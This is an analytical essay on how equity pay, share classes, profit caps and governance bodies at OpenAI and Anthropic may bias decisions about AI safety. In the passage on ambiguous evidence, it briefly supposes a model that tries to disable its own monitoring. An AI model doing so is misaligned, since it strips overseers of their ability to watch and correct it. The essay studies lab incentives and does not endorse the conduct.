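Anthropic's listing gave its staff some further protection, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars listed companies from retaliating against employees who report suspected securities fraud to federal authorities, Congress or a supervisor. An Anthropic employee who reasonably believed that the company was misleading investors about a model's safety could now rely on this law, even if no AI rule covered the danger. OpenAI's staff will not have this protection until the company goes public.

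### Losing money through the share price

An employee who can criticise her company without penalty may still lose money if the criticism lowers the value of her stock. Suppose a former employee owns $5 million of vested stock. If the company cancels it because she broke an agreement, she alone loses the $5 million. If she is free to speak and her criticism lowers the share price by 2%, she loses $100,000, and every other shareholder also loses 2% of the value of their stock.

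A single critic rarely moves the price of a company worth more than $1 trillion. But investors react most to evidence that could delay an important product or bring in regulators, so the potential loss is largest for the most important disclosures. If her evidence made the price fall by 10%, she would lose $500,000, and insider trading law would prevent her from selling first.

Former staff may be preoccupied with their stock even without any penalty from the company. Fortune (2026) interviewed a former OpenAI researcher named Ho, who had started his own company and still held vested OpenAI equity that he could not sell. He was stressed about what would happen to it, and said, "It's this huge proportion of my net worth."

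Almost all the reforms since 2024 limit what an employer can take away. These include OpenAI's promise not to take back vested units, the letter's first principle, SB 53 and the proposed federal law. None of them would compensate a critic for a fall in the share price, and it is hard to see how a law could do so without paying people to damage their former employers.

Equal access to tender offers is a partial exception. OpenAI adopted it so that former staff could turn their stock into cash, but a person who has sold her stock has less to lose if its price falls. A former employee with $10 million of units would have had $8 million left at risk after selling up to the old $2 million limit, whereas a $10 million limit would let her sell everything if there were enough buyers.

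An employee can also avoid both kinds of loss by leaving before she owns any equity. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before his equity would have vested. He said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", but he had given up his entire grant.

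## What investors own and what they can press for

Outside investors own much of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they gain, as staff do, when the companies' value rises. An investor may hold a claim on a company's money, power over its decisions, or both. An ordinary share carries both, since it entitles its holder to part of the profits and a vote.

OpenAI and Anthropic have separated financial stakes from voting power. Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 14%, but the class of stock created for such partners normally has no vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of Anthropic's directors, though its single share carries no claim on the company's money. Investors without votes can still press a company by attaching conditions to new money or refusing to invest again.

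### OpenAI's profit cap

When OpenAI set up its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it negotiated a limit on returns with each investor. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the company expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. Any excess would go to the nonprofit. In an example from Fortune (2024), an investor who put in $1 million could get back at most $100 million. If her share of the profits came to $250 million, she would keep $100 million and the nonprofit would receive $150 million.

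The cap was meant to send most of the value from an extreme success to the public. It could also make investors less willing to gamble. Suppose this investor can choose between a careful strategy that is certain to pay her $100 million and a fast one that has a one-in-five chance of paying $1 billion and otherwise pays nothing. Without a cap, the fast strategy pays $200 million on average, twice as much as the careful one. With the cap, its average payoff falls to $20 million.

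The cap has no such effect on smaller gambles. If the careful strategy pays $10 million and the fast one offers a one-in-five chance of $100 million, the investor does better on average by gambling, with or without a cap. A cap of 100 times their investment therefore restrained investors only when they were already close to an enormous gain.

Along with the cap, OpenAI allowed only a minority of its directors to hold a financial stake in the subsidiary at any time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission, including decisions on payments to investors and staff.

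The limits on investors' profits may have been looser than they appeared. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites press reports that the cap was due to rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. Ten such increases would raise a cap of 100 times the original investment to about 619 times.

In May 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would drop its capped-profit structure. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* quotes his explanation that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate the race to artificial general intelligence. Competition makes enormous profits less likely for any single company, but it also makes a cap harder to keep, because investors can put their money into a rival without one.

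### The October 2025 restructuring

OpenAI replaced the capped claims with ordinary stock when it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its right to everything above the caps and received about 26% of the stock. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) valued this stake at about $130 billion. The foundation will receive more stock if OpenAI's valuation reaches a set milestone.

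The table compares what the nonprofit would receive under each arrangement from a simplified company with no employee equity and one outside investor, who put in $1 million under a 100-times cap.

| Total profits paid out | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $0 | $13 million |
| $100 million | $0 | $26 million |
| $250 million | $150 million | $65 million |
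| $1 billion | $900 million | $260 million |

The nonprofit does better with stock until profits reach about $135 million, and worse above that. The restructuring therefore gave it more money in the more likely outcomes and much less in the extreme ones that the cap was designed for. It also gave investors a reason to want more profit at every level, because their returns are no longer capped.

After the restructuring, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth around $135 billion, according to Fortune (2025). It had invested more than $13 billion since 2019 and reportedly had a claim to roughly 49% of OpenAI's profits, which complicated the restructuring, according to The Decoder. The two companies announced that Microsoft supported the restructuring as part of a new agreement (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032 but lost its exclusive right to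 supply cloud computing.

The remaining 47% belonged to other investors and to current and former staff. These percentages have probably fallen since, because OpenAI issued $122 billion of new stock in March 2026. The next table shows the estimated effect, assuming that the October holders bought none of the new stock and OpenAI issued no other shares.

| Holder | October 2025 | After the March 2026 round | Value after the round |
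|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | 22.3% | $190 billion |
| Microsoft | 27% | 23.1% | $197 billion |
| Other investors and staff | 47% | 40.3% | $343 billion |
| Buyers in the round | 0% | 14.3% | $122 billion |

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) still gives the foundation's stake as 26%, which may be the October 2025 figure. Dilution does not reduce the foundation's control, because an agreement with California's attorney general lets it appoint and remove every director of the company, however much stock it owns.

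The foundation has both power over OpenAI and a financial stake in it, whereas Anthropic's trust has only power. If OpenAI's share price fell 10%, the foundation would lose about $19 billion that it could otherwise give away. Its directors might be reluctant to approve a safety measure that shrank the charity's budget by that much, even though they would not lose the money personally. Many of them also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

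OpenAI has partly separated the roles. Zico Kolter, who chairs its Safety and Security Committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

### Money that depended on the restructuring

Investors gave OpenAI strong reasons to change its structure. In October 2025, SoftBank reportedly approved the remaining $22.5 billion of an investment it had announced in March, on the condition that OpenAI complete the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). That was far more than OpenAI's projected 2025 revenue of about $13 billion.

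*Obsolete* reports that participants in two funding rounds could also reclaim money they had already committed, a total of $26.6 billion plus interest, if OpenAI did not free itself from nonprofit control by certain deadlines. OpenAI would have struggled to return the money if it had already spent it on computing power.

Investors got only part of what these terms called for. OpenAI removed the profit cap and gave them ordinary stock, but it abandoned its plan to separate the business completely from the nonprofit, which kept its formal power over decisions. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also had leverage, because they had to approve the restructuring.

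Under these conditions, if OpenAI's directors had decided in September 2025 that the cap was worth keeping for safety reasons, they would have risked losing $22.5 billion from SoftBank. This doesn't prove that investors forced the change. OpenAI's managers also wanted a simpler structure because it would help them raise money, and they may have welcomed a deadline that put pressure on everyone else.

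### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic divides money and votes among five classes of stock. The table follows the descriptions in its prospectus:

| Class | Main holders | Claim on money | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and staff | Yes | One per share, up to 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Business partners | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
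| F | A company owned by the seven founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters |

Amazon and Google are among the holders of Anthropic's Class N shares, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). Class N shares make up about 42% of Anthropic's outstanding stock and carry no votes, but they become voting Class A shares if Amazon or Google sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. An unhappy partner can therefore sell its stake but can't use it to vote against management.

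Class F is a single share, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock. It decides most shareholder votes, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once there have been fewer than three founders at Anthropic for 90 days.

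The founders need this share because their ordinary holdings would give them only a minority of the votes. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the listing price of $83. Together, the seven own about 22% of Class A, so if they all vote the same way, they control about 61% of the general vote once Class F is included.

Lichtenberg reports that a founder can give away 98% of her shares and still have a say over Class F. She would keep about 4.8 million shares, worth $400 million at the listing price. Her influence would stay the same, but a 10% fall in the share price would cost her $40 million instead of $2 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

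Outside investors had more formal influence before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes the charter in force that October. Investors with voting preferred stock elected one director, Yasmin Razavi. If she did not approve certain new share issues, such as a new employee option plan, terms protecting investors from dilution could apply. Now that the company has listed, the founders' share normally determines who fills every seat the trust does not control.

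### What the trust can do, and who can overrule it

The trust has five seats. Trustees are meant to have no financial stake in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and elect their successors. In October 2026, the trust had four trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; the security expert Richard Fontaine; the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

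The trustees' power is indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its prospectus, denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. If the trustees think the company is releasing a dangerous model, they can advise the board and replace the directors they elected. Directors can own stock, and they were among the people allowed to sell shares on the first day of trading.

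An empty seat can also leave the trust without a board majority. In October, only three of its four seats were filled, so its directors had as many votes as the other directors. If the board had split along those lines over a release, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would normally have broken the tie under the charter then in force.

The trust is independent only if the people it might restrain cannot easily overrule it. Before the listing, investors seem to have had that power. According to a paper comparing the two companies' structures, described in Fortune (2026), a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the arrangement. In a post, loops found no such clause in the charter, which allowed the trust's share to become ordinary stock only with the trust's consent, and inferred that the investors' power must come from the trust agreement, which was not public.

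On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders' 50.1% vote cannot overrule the trust without the employees' support. Employees have this say through Class E, but accounts differ on which matters it covers. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), a Reuters report from before the filing, describes planned tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues, while Popular AI refers to votes on "specified protections".

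These descriptions do not make clear which of the trust's decisions the two groups can reverse, or how large a majority of employees they need. How Anthropic distributes Class E votes also matters. If every employee has one vote, recent recruits could outvote early staff. If votes rise with length of service or seniority, people with large fortunes in Anthropic stock would have more say.

If directors chosen by the trustees block a release and the share price falls, founders and employees lose money while the trustees lose nothing. An override would let the founders and employees reverse that decision, which is a serious weakness if equity biases judgement about safety.

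There is also a good case for an override. The trustees choose their own successors, so without an override, nobody could correct a trust that had become incompetent or fallen under a rival's influence. Requiring both founders and employees to agree is a stronger safeguard than leaving the power with investors. Many staff joined Anthropic because they worry about AI risk, and they may know more about a dangerous model than trustees who have other jobs.

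### What public benefit status allows

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public purpose stated in the company's charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

Anthropic's public purpose gives its directors legal freedom to spend money on safety. If the board delays a model and the company loses $5 billion in sales, the board can defend the decision by citing that purpose, even if shareholders never recover the money. Directors of ordinary companies also have considerable freedom, but they usually have to connect such a decision to shareholders' long-term interests.

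However, the law does not specify how much weight directors must give each interest. A board that released the model and explained that the company needs revenue to pursue its mission would probably also meet its duty. Courts generally accept a balancing decision if the directors were informed and disinterested and a sensible person could have approved the result. Under Delaware law, owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest in these decisions, so a director with $100 million of shares can vote on a costly safety measure.

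Only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue to enforce the balancing duty. At a private company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares, which is about $17 billion of stock for OpenAI at its $852 billion valuation. At a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough if that is less than 2%. Anthropic's listing therefore allowed anyone with about 24,100 shares at $83 each, including many of its own staff, to sue.

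Members of the public harmed by an AI system cannot sue under this duty, although other laws may help them. Only shareholders can enforce it, and they could lose money if a lawsuit forced the company to accept lower profits. They may also sue because they think directors have given shareholders' interests too little weight.

California's attorney general is an additional outside enforcer for OpenAI. Their agreement requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. It also lets the Safety and Security Committee stop a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. On paper, the rule for directors is stricter than Anthropic's general duty to balance interests. But OpenAI publishes little about its governance, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether directors had followed the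 rule.

### Whether votes can protect safety spending

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters report, describes Anthropic as having insulated itself from investor pressure so that it can pursue what it considers best for humanity. An investment fund that dislikes Anthropic's safety budget cannot replace the founders or win a shareholder vote against them. If Class F disappears, the board will divide into three groups with three-year terms, so a hostile shareholder could not replace all the directors at once.

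Investors have accepted weak voting rights in companies they want to own. Of 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, cited by Lichtenberg. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. This does not show that founder control improves performance, because strong companies can demand these terms most easily. But the figures suggest that Anthropic can limit outsiders' votes without losing access to capital.

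But voting control lets the founders follow their own judgement without guaranteeing that they spend on safety. Each founder has about $20 billion of stock, and the company's formal rules may not require them to put a difficult decision to anyone else. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for Anthropic's board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. He called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designated substitute makes the initial decision that a model is safe enough to release.

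Whoever controls the votes also cannot make customers wait for a new model or suppliers forgo payment. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) report in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that Anthropic had $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure. That is more than six years of revenue at the third-quarter 2026 rate, and the payments are due whether or not a new model is ready. Mowshowitz attributes that quarter's slower growth partly to a strong competing model from OpenAI and customers' dislike of several Claude models. If he is right, customers can slow a company's growth within months if its models fall behind.

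Competition appears to have limited what Anthropic will promise. According to Mowshowitz, the company will not slow frontier development on its own, and it told investors that it would lose to rivals if it failed to use AI to speed up its research. Shareholder votes cannot explain its refusal to slow down alone, because the founders could outvote any shareholder who objected to a unilateral pause. The founders may believe that a pause by one company would not make AI safer, and they could believe this even if they had no stock.

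Anthropic can afford a short delay to a model if its leaders want one. Its revenue averaged $5.6 billion a month in the third quarter, and losing all of that for one month would use up only about 2% of the roughly $250 billion it has after the listing. A delayed model would cost much less, because customers would keep paying for existing ones. A pause of several years would be much harder to afford, because the company would still have to meet its infrastructure commitments while customers moved to rivals.

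OpenAI has yet to list, so it may have to negotiate with new investors sooner. An expert told Fortune in June 2026 that if OpenAI's structure prevented it from listing at a reasonable valuation, it would not be surprising for the company to ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement.

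## The argument that equity biases safety decisions

Anthropic's founders can outvote shareholders who object to safety spending, but each founder also owns about $20 billion of the company's stock. Most of their advisers own stock too. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this an extreme conflict of interest. A lab's stock would probably fall if the lab stopped building and releasing models, so almost everyone whose job is to warn about a dangerous model could lose a fortune by giving that warning.

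The argument has four premises:

1. Founders and staff hold much of their wealth in one company.
2. Some safety measures lower that company's expected value.
3. People's judgements bend toward their interests.
4. These people influence the company's decisions.

If all four are true, a company that pays in equity is less likely to adopt costly safety measures than one that pays the same people the same amount in cash. The comparison has to be with cash because employees without stock still have well-paid jobs to protect. The conclusion is about likelihood, so one cautious decision by a rich founder does not refute it.

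The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic in November 2025 to work on how its Claude models should behave, describes two ways equity could distort safety decisions. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) and the discussion below it, he separates biased judgement from a conflict of goals. An evaluator may underestimate a model's danger because she owns stock, or she may estimate it correctly and still prefer a release that is good for her and bad for the world. Better evidence could correct the bias but not the conflict of goals.

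### Owners, managers and the public

Economists have long studied conflicts of this kind, mostly to explain why managers fail to serve shareholders. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines an agency relationship as one in which a person (the principal) engages another (the agent) to act for her and make some of the decisions. Because their interests differ, the principal pays to monitor the agent, the agent may pay to guarantee good behaviour, and some loss usually remains. Jensen and Meckling call the total "agency costs".

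Their main example is a manager who owns her whole company. Each dollar the company spends on a plush office costs her a dollar. If she sells 5% of the stock, each dollar costs her only 95 cents and the new shareholders pay the rest, so she spends more. The smaller her stake, the more company money she will spend on things that only she values.

Jensen and Meckling include charitable contributions among the non-financial benefits a manager can get from company spending, and a safety measure that reduces profits could also be one. An Anthropic founder with 240 million shares owns about 1.8% of the outstanding stock, so a measure that costs the company $1 billion costs her about $18 million. If she would give up as much as $50 million to see it adopted, she supports it. With a 10% stake, it would cost her $100 million and she would oppose it.

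Giving a manager more equity therefore brings her interests closer to those of shareholders. The model assumes that outside owners care only about the money the company makes them, and it doesn't count members of the public whom the products might harm among the principals. Equity can reduce managers' conflict with shareholders while worsening their conflict with the public.

### Paying for what is easy to measure

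Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argue in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that so many employers pay fixed wages, even though bonuses would make people work harder, because most jobs combine several tasks and a bonus for one draws effort away from the others. For example, critics of paying teachers by test scores expect teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure.

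With two tasks, a simple version of their model sets a worker's pay as:

pay = β + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂

β is a fixed salary, x₁ and x₂ are her measured results on the two tasks, and α₁ and α₂ determine how much she earns for each. Measurements contain random errors, so a larger bonus also makes her income riskier. With only one task, her payoff is her expected pay, minus the cost of her effort, minus ½rα²σ². Here r is her dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the error. Noisy measurement is therefore a reason to keep bonuses small even when a job has only one task.

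At an AI lab, x₁ might be progress on a product and x₂ the search for hidden dangers in a model. Disasters that did not happen are hard to measure, so α₂ is close to zero. An hour of either task takes the same effort, and any bonus for product work gives a researcher a reason to spend less time searching. If the search is important enough, the company does best to drop the product bonus and pay her a fixed salary. This works only if she will do a reasonable amount of both tasks without a bonus.

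Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend dividing jobs by how easily an employer can measure the work. People whose results are easy to measure should have strong incentives, and the rest should have weak ones. An AI company would follow this advice if it paid risk evaluators in cash and let product engineers keep their stock.

The theory fits equity less well than it fits bonuses. A share price covers much more than a test score, because investors consider accidents and lawsuits as well as sales, but it leaves out dangers investors cannot see and harm the company never has to pay for. Equity is also a weak reward for one person's daily work. Someone with $40 million of stock in a $1.5 trillion company owns about 0.003% of it, so she gains about $27 if she adds $1 million to the company's value.

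Promotions probably affect how an employee spends her week much more than equity does. An OpenAI employee made this point in the discussion of the online essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*. The employee wrote that people there get promotions and resources for work that is obviously useful to the company, and that safety research does better if it also improves a model's abilities or prevents an embarrassing failure in a current product. A company that paid entirely in cash but promoted people this way would keep much of the bias.

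### What different holdings reward

The premise about concentrated wealth is true of Anthropic's founders. All seven filed to sell stock around the listing, for a total of $1.96 billion, according to *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks* (Tangermann, 2026). Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold about $280 million, which is enough to make anyone financially secure for life but was only about 1.4% of each one's holdings.

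One objection is that money matters less to people who already have plenty. The OpenAI employee guessed that many senior colleagues no longer work for financial gain, and that the very able people who care mainly about money leave after a few years. This is plausible, though people may misjudge their own motives and their friends'. Extra billions can pay for political influence, new companies or philanthropy, so even someone who wants no more luxury can have a reason to care about the share price.

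The form of the equity matters as well as the amount. An option at Anthropic's average exercise price of $2.91 behaves almost like a share. If the share price falls 5% from $83, the gain on the option falls 5.2%.

A new option with an exercise price of $83 gains value when the share price rises but cannot be worth less than zero. Economists call this lopsided payoff convexity. The table compares three strategies, each with two possible share prices when the options expire.

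| Possible share prices | Average share price | Average gain on an option at $2.91 | Average gain on an option at $83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $73 or $93, with equal chances | $83.00 | $80.09 | $5.00 |
| $0 or $166, with equal chances | $83.00 | $81.55 | $41.50 |
| $0 (60% chance) or $166 (40% chance) | $66.40 | $65.24 | $33.20 |

The last strategy destroys a fifth of the company's value on average. Shareholders and early employees would do better with the safe strategy, but someone with only new options would, on average, gain more than six times as much from the gamble.

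This effect is probably small at Anthropic, because its options have a low average exercise price and its restricted stock units (RSUs) have none. Risk-averse employees may also prefer a likely small gain to an uncertain large one. Convexity is a stronger concern at a company that grants many new options at a high exercise price, or where the share price has fallen so far that staff would lose nothing if it fell further.

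### Whether safety lowers a company's value

Some safety measures may make a company more valuable. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported on November 30 that Anthropic's shares jumped after it announced the pause. Earlier, Anthropic lost government contracts for refusing to give the US military unrestricted use of its technology, and its Claude app then rose to first place in US app stores. Axios concludes that it is unclear whether the refusal reduced revenue on balance. Anthropic's leaders evidently do not expect talk of safety to put investors off. Dario Amodei praised the company's "obsession with safety" just before ringing the Nasdaq's opening bell, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

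Safety may well be good for business. Business customers want models that do not leak data or delete files, and a reputation for care can attract researchers and reassure regulators. If every safety measure raised the share price, equity would encourage safety and the argument would fail.

The argument that equity biases safety decisions requires only that some safety measures cost the company money. A company has commercial reasons to adopt profitable measures whoever owns its stock. The difficult cases are measures that mostly benefit outsiders, such as an extra six months of testing for a danger that customers would never notice.

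The rise in Anthropic's share price is also hard to interpret. Investors may have liked the company's caution, or they may have taken the pause as a sign that the model was unusually powerful. The stock was volatile in the weeks after the listing. A favourable reaction to a pause is also weak evidence of how investors would react if Anthropic gave up frontier development altogether.

### Whether owners would avoid disaster

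Another objection is that equity should make a company's owners careful, because a disaster would ruin them. This is partly right. A person with $20 billion of stock has a strong financial reason to prevent an accident that would destroy the company, but no financial reason to consider the harm to everyone else.

A hypothetical company worth $1 trillion can raise its value by 2%, or $20 billion, by skipping a safety test. Skipping the test also creates a 1% chance of an accident that would destroy the company. The expected loss from the accident is $10 billion, so the owners' expected net gain is about $10 billion. If the accident would also cause $10 trillion of harm to other people, the expected cost to them is $100 billion, about ten times the owners' gain.

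Making the company pay for the damage would not close this gap. Shareholders are not normally liable for more than they have invested, so they have nothing more to lose after the first $1 trillion of damage.

Employees with most of their wealth in the company may be more careful than this calculation suggests. An employee with $40 million of stock and $2 million of other savings would gain $800,000 if the step succeeded, but there would be a 1% chance of her wealth falling from $42 million to $2 million. If each doubling of wealth is equally valuable to her, as economists often assume, she should want the company to run the test.

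The table shows the highest chance of disaster at which skipping the test would still be worthwhile from different points of view.

| Point of view | Highest acceptable chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| An investor who owns many other assets | About 2% |
| The employee with $40 million of stock | About 0.6% |
| Everyone, including people outside the company | About 0.2% |

Between 0.2% and 0.6%, even the cautious employee would gain from a step that is bad for the world. The example also shows a drawback of selling shares. Moving most of her money into other assets would give her less reason to favour growth, but also less reason to fear the company's collapse.

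Outside investors are often closer to the top row because they spread their money across many companies. *Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023) argues that venture capitalists have increasingly stopped monitoring startups. They give founders more control and promise not to replace them, while startups defy regulators and lose billions of dollars. A fund that profits mainly from a few very large successes can still do well when many of its other companies fail.

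Catastrophes that destroy more than the company make the problem worse, because shareholders can lose only the value of their stock. *Irresponsible Companies* points out that bankruptcy and the end of the world cost an owner the same amount of money. In its example, a company must choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world and a certain loss of 20% of its market share. If the company's value depends on market share, the first option costs owners 10% of that value on average and the second costs them 20%, so a company that followed only its financial interests would risk destroying the world.

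Real owners also care about their children and want to stay alive, so few would knowingly make that choice. Biased judgement is therefore a more realistic worry than indifference. A founder who would never accept a 10% chance of catastrophe may persuade herself that the chance is 0.1%.

### How interests bend judgement

Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people demand more evidence for conclusions they dislike than for those they want to be true. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio describes doing this himself. He long played down colleagues' warnings that they were building something unsafe, "believing what I needed to believe" to continue his research. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a solution in time.

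Bengio wanted to protect work he loved, not stock. His account supports the premise that interests bias judgement, but it also shows that a researcher paid entirely in cash can have the same bias.

In the comments on Carlsmith's post, a critic asked why he felt comfortable taking equity. An Anthropic employee with equity answered that it had little effect on their own decisions. They had often argued inside the company for commercially costly measures and could not recall thinking about the stock while doing so. Other influences, such as friends, a secure high-status job and the pleasure of being in the know, seemed much larger. Someone replied that people are not aware of everything that affects their decisions, so failing to notice a bias is weak evidence that it is absent. The employee accepted that outsiders had reason to doubt this self-assessment.

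The problem is worst when the evidence is ambiguous. An honest employee has little room to explain away a model that has just tried to disable its own monitoring, but if a test fails in one run out of fifty, she can plausibly blame the model or the test. Many decisions about AI risk rest on ambiguous evidence, and a small preference repeated over hundreds of them could change a company's policy without anyone acting in bad faith.

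Loyalty can also bias safety decisions, even when no money is involved. Holden Karnofsky, a prominent funder of AI safety work, is married to Daniela Amodei. He wrote in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that her selling all her stock would make little difference to his conflict of interest, because he could not claim to be impartial about a company whose president was his wife, "equity or no". An employee whose closest friends all work at one lab has a weaker form of the same conflict.

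Competition is another explanation for weak safety measures. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety because falling behind would be too damaging. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety but feared racing would force it to cut corners. He also thought colleagues sometimes had "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which made it easier to justify pressing ahead.

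Someone without any bias can support a fast release because a careless rival would otherwise take the lead, and keeping a careful company in front may reduce the overall danger. One commenter on *Irresponsible Companies* considers this a sensible argument but worries that people at so many different labs believe it about their own employer. They cannot all work for the most responsible company. Equity would produce this pattern, but so would employees' loyalty or a tendency to join companies they already admire.

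If equity is only one of several sources of bias, paying employees in cash would not make them impartial. It could still help, because the biases mostly push in the same direction and a company can change how it pays people more easily than it can change who their friends are.

### Who joins and who stays

Even if stock never changed anyone's mind, employees might think alike because the company may have attracted people who already believed its work was safe. *Irresponsible Companies* gives an example in which a project has a 10% chance of causing human extinction, but people's estimates of that risk vary widely. Only those who think the risk is very low take jobs at the company, so everyone there sincerely supports the project.

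The OpenAI employee considered this effect "very real" at the company. Many people who worry about extinction from AI refuse to join, and some who do join become stressed and leave. The employee estimated that the vast majority of OpenAI's staff do not consider extinction a serious concern.

Anthropic has tried to counter this selection effect by asking job applicants about its stock going to zero. One applicant told Axios that, in the question's scenario, the company had abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons. Others remembered a milder question about safety and revenue. A poster on the workplace site Blind answered honestly that they would not be happy, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer.

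*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic's staff as including both effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money and careers, and people hoping to profit from its stock market listing. Rapid hiring and a soaring valuation probably made the second group larger. Paying staff in cash instead of equity would not necessarily change this, because a salary of several million dollars a year also attracts people who want to be rich.

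Selection makes it hard to measure the effect of equity. If employees with the most stock are also the most optimistic about safety, the stock may have made them optimistic, or the optimists may have joined early and stayed. Equity can also affect who stays. An employee who becomes worried and quits gives up her unvested stock and her influence over decisions, and the colleagues who remain are less worried on average.

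### Researchers, executives and public advocates

A researcher with $40 million of stock loses $2 million if the share price falls 5%. That holding is a little less than the average for Anthropic's staff, though that average is misleading. But one employee rarely moves the price. If her objection to a release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a 5% fall, her expected loss is $2,000.

The risk to her career could matter much more. If objecting also creates a 1% chance that she will lose her job and $10 million of unvested stock, the expected cost is $100,000. According to the OpenAI employee, people there rarely lose their jobs because they worry about extinction. They more often feel sidelined and leave, which still means giving up their unvested stock.

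Because one employee's view seldom decides anything, she also risks little by believing what is comfortable. She can accept a colleague's reassuring interpretation of a test without expecting her own judgement to cause a disaster. If a hundred colleagues who share her financial interest do the same, the company may miss a danger that any one of them could have reported.

Employees have more influence when they act together. According to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft in November 2023 after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and the board gave way. Their stock gave them a common financial interest, though loyalty to Altman and to each other would have been enough reason for many to join the threat.

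An executive's decision to delay a model could by itself lower the share price by 5%, and a founder with $20 billion of stock would then lose $1 billion. The argument is therefore strongest for the few people who make the final decision about a release, and for the managers who choose what evidence reaches them. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, the former OpenAI employee William Saunders proposes that such decisions should at least involve people without vast amounts of money or power at stake.

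Equity may make an evaluator's warnings more credible. If she recommends a delay that will cost her $2 million, colleagues know she means it. They may also listen more readily to someone who shares their loss than to someone paid differently. A commenter on *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* called this the strongest objection to the proposal, but still favoured cash.

Another commenter replied that a company with sound procedures would act on the estimated risk, however much the warning cost the person who gave it. Few companies have procedures that good, so credibility matters. But the $2 million that makes the evaluator's warning credible also discourages her from giving it.

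Some people have clearly spoken against their own financial interests in public. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook cofounder and early Anthropic investor, stood to gain billions from the company's listing but has repeatedly warned that AI is advancing too fast for society to control, according to a New York Times article quoted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Coxon gave up his Anthropic grant but still owns OpenAI stock, so his warnings about the whole industry could cost him money. Carlsmith decided to accept equity for now, but wrote that AI has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future.

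These people show that some equity holders still speak out, but they probably risk little by giving general warnings. Investors have heard for years that AI might be dangerous, and some people dismiss the claim as marketing. An equity holder has more to lose by publishing evidence against her own company's next model, or by campaigning for a law that would stop the industry from training larger ones.

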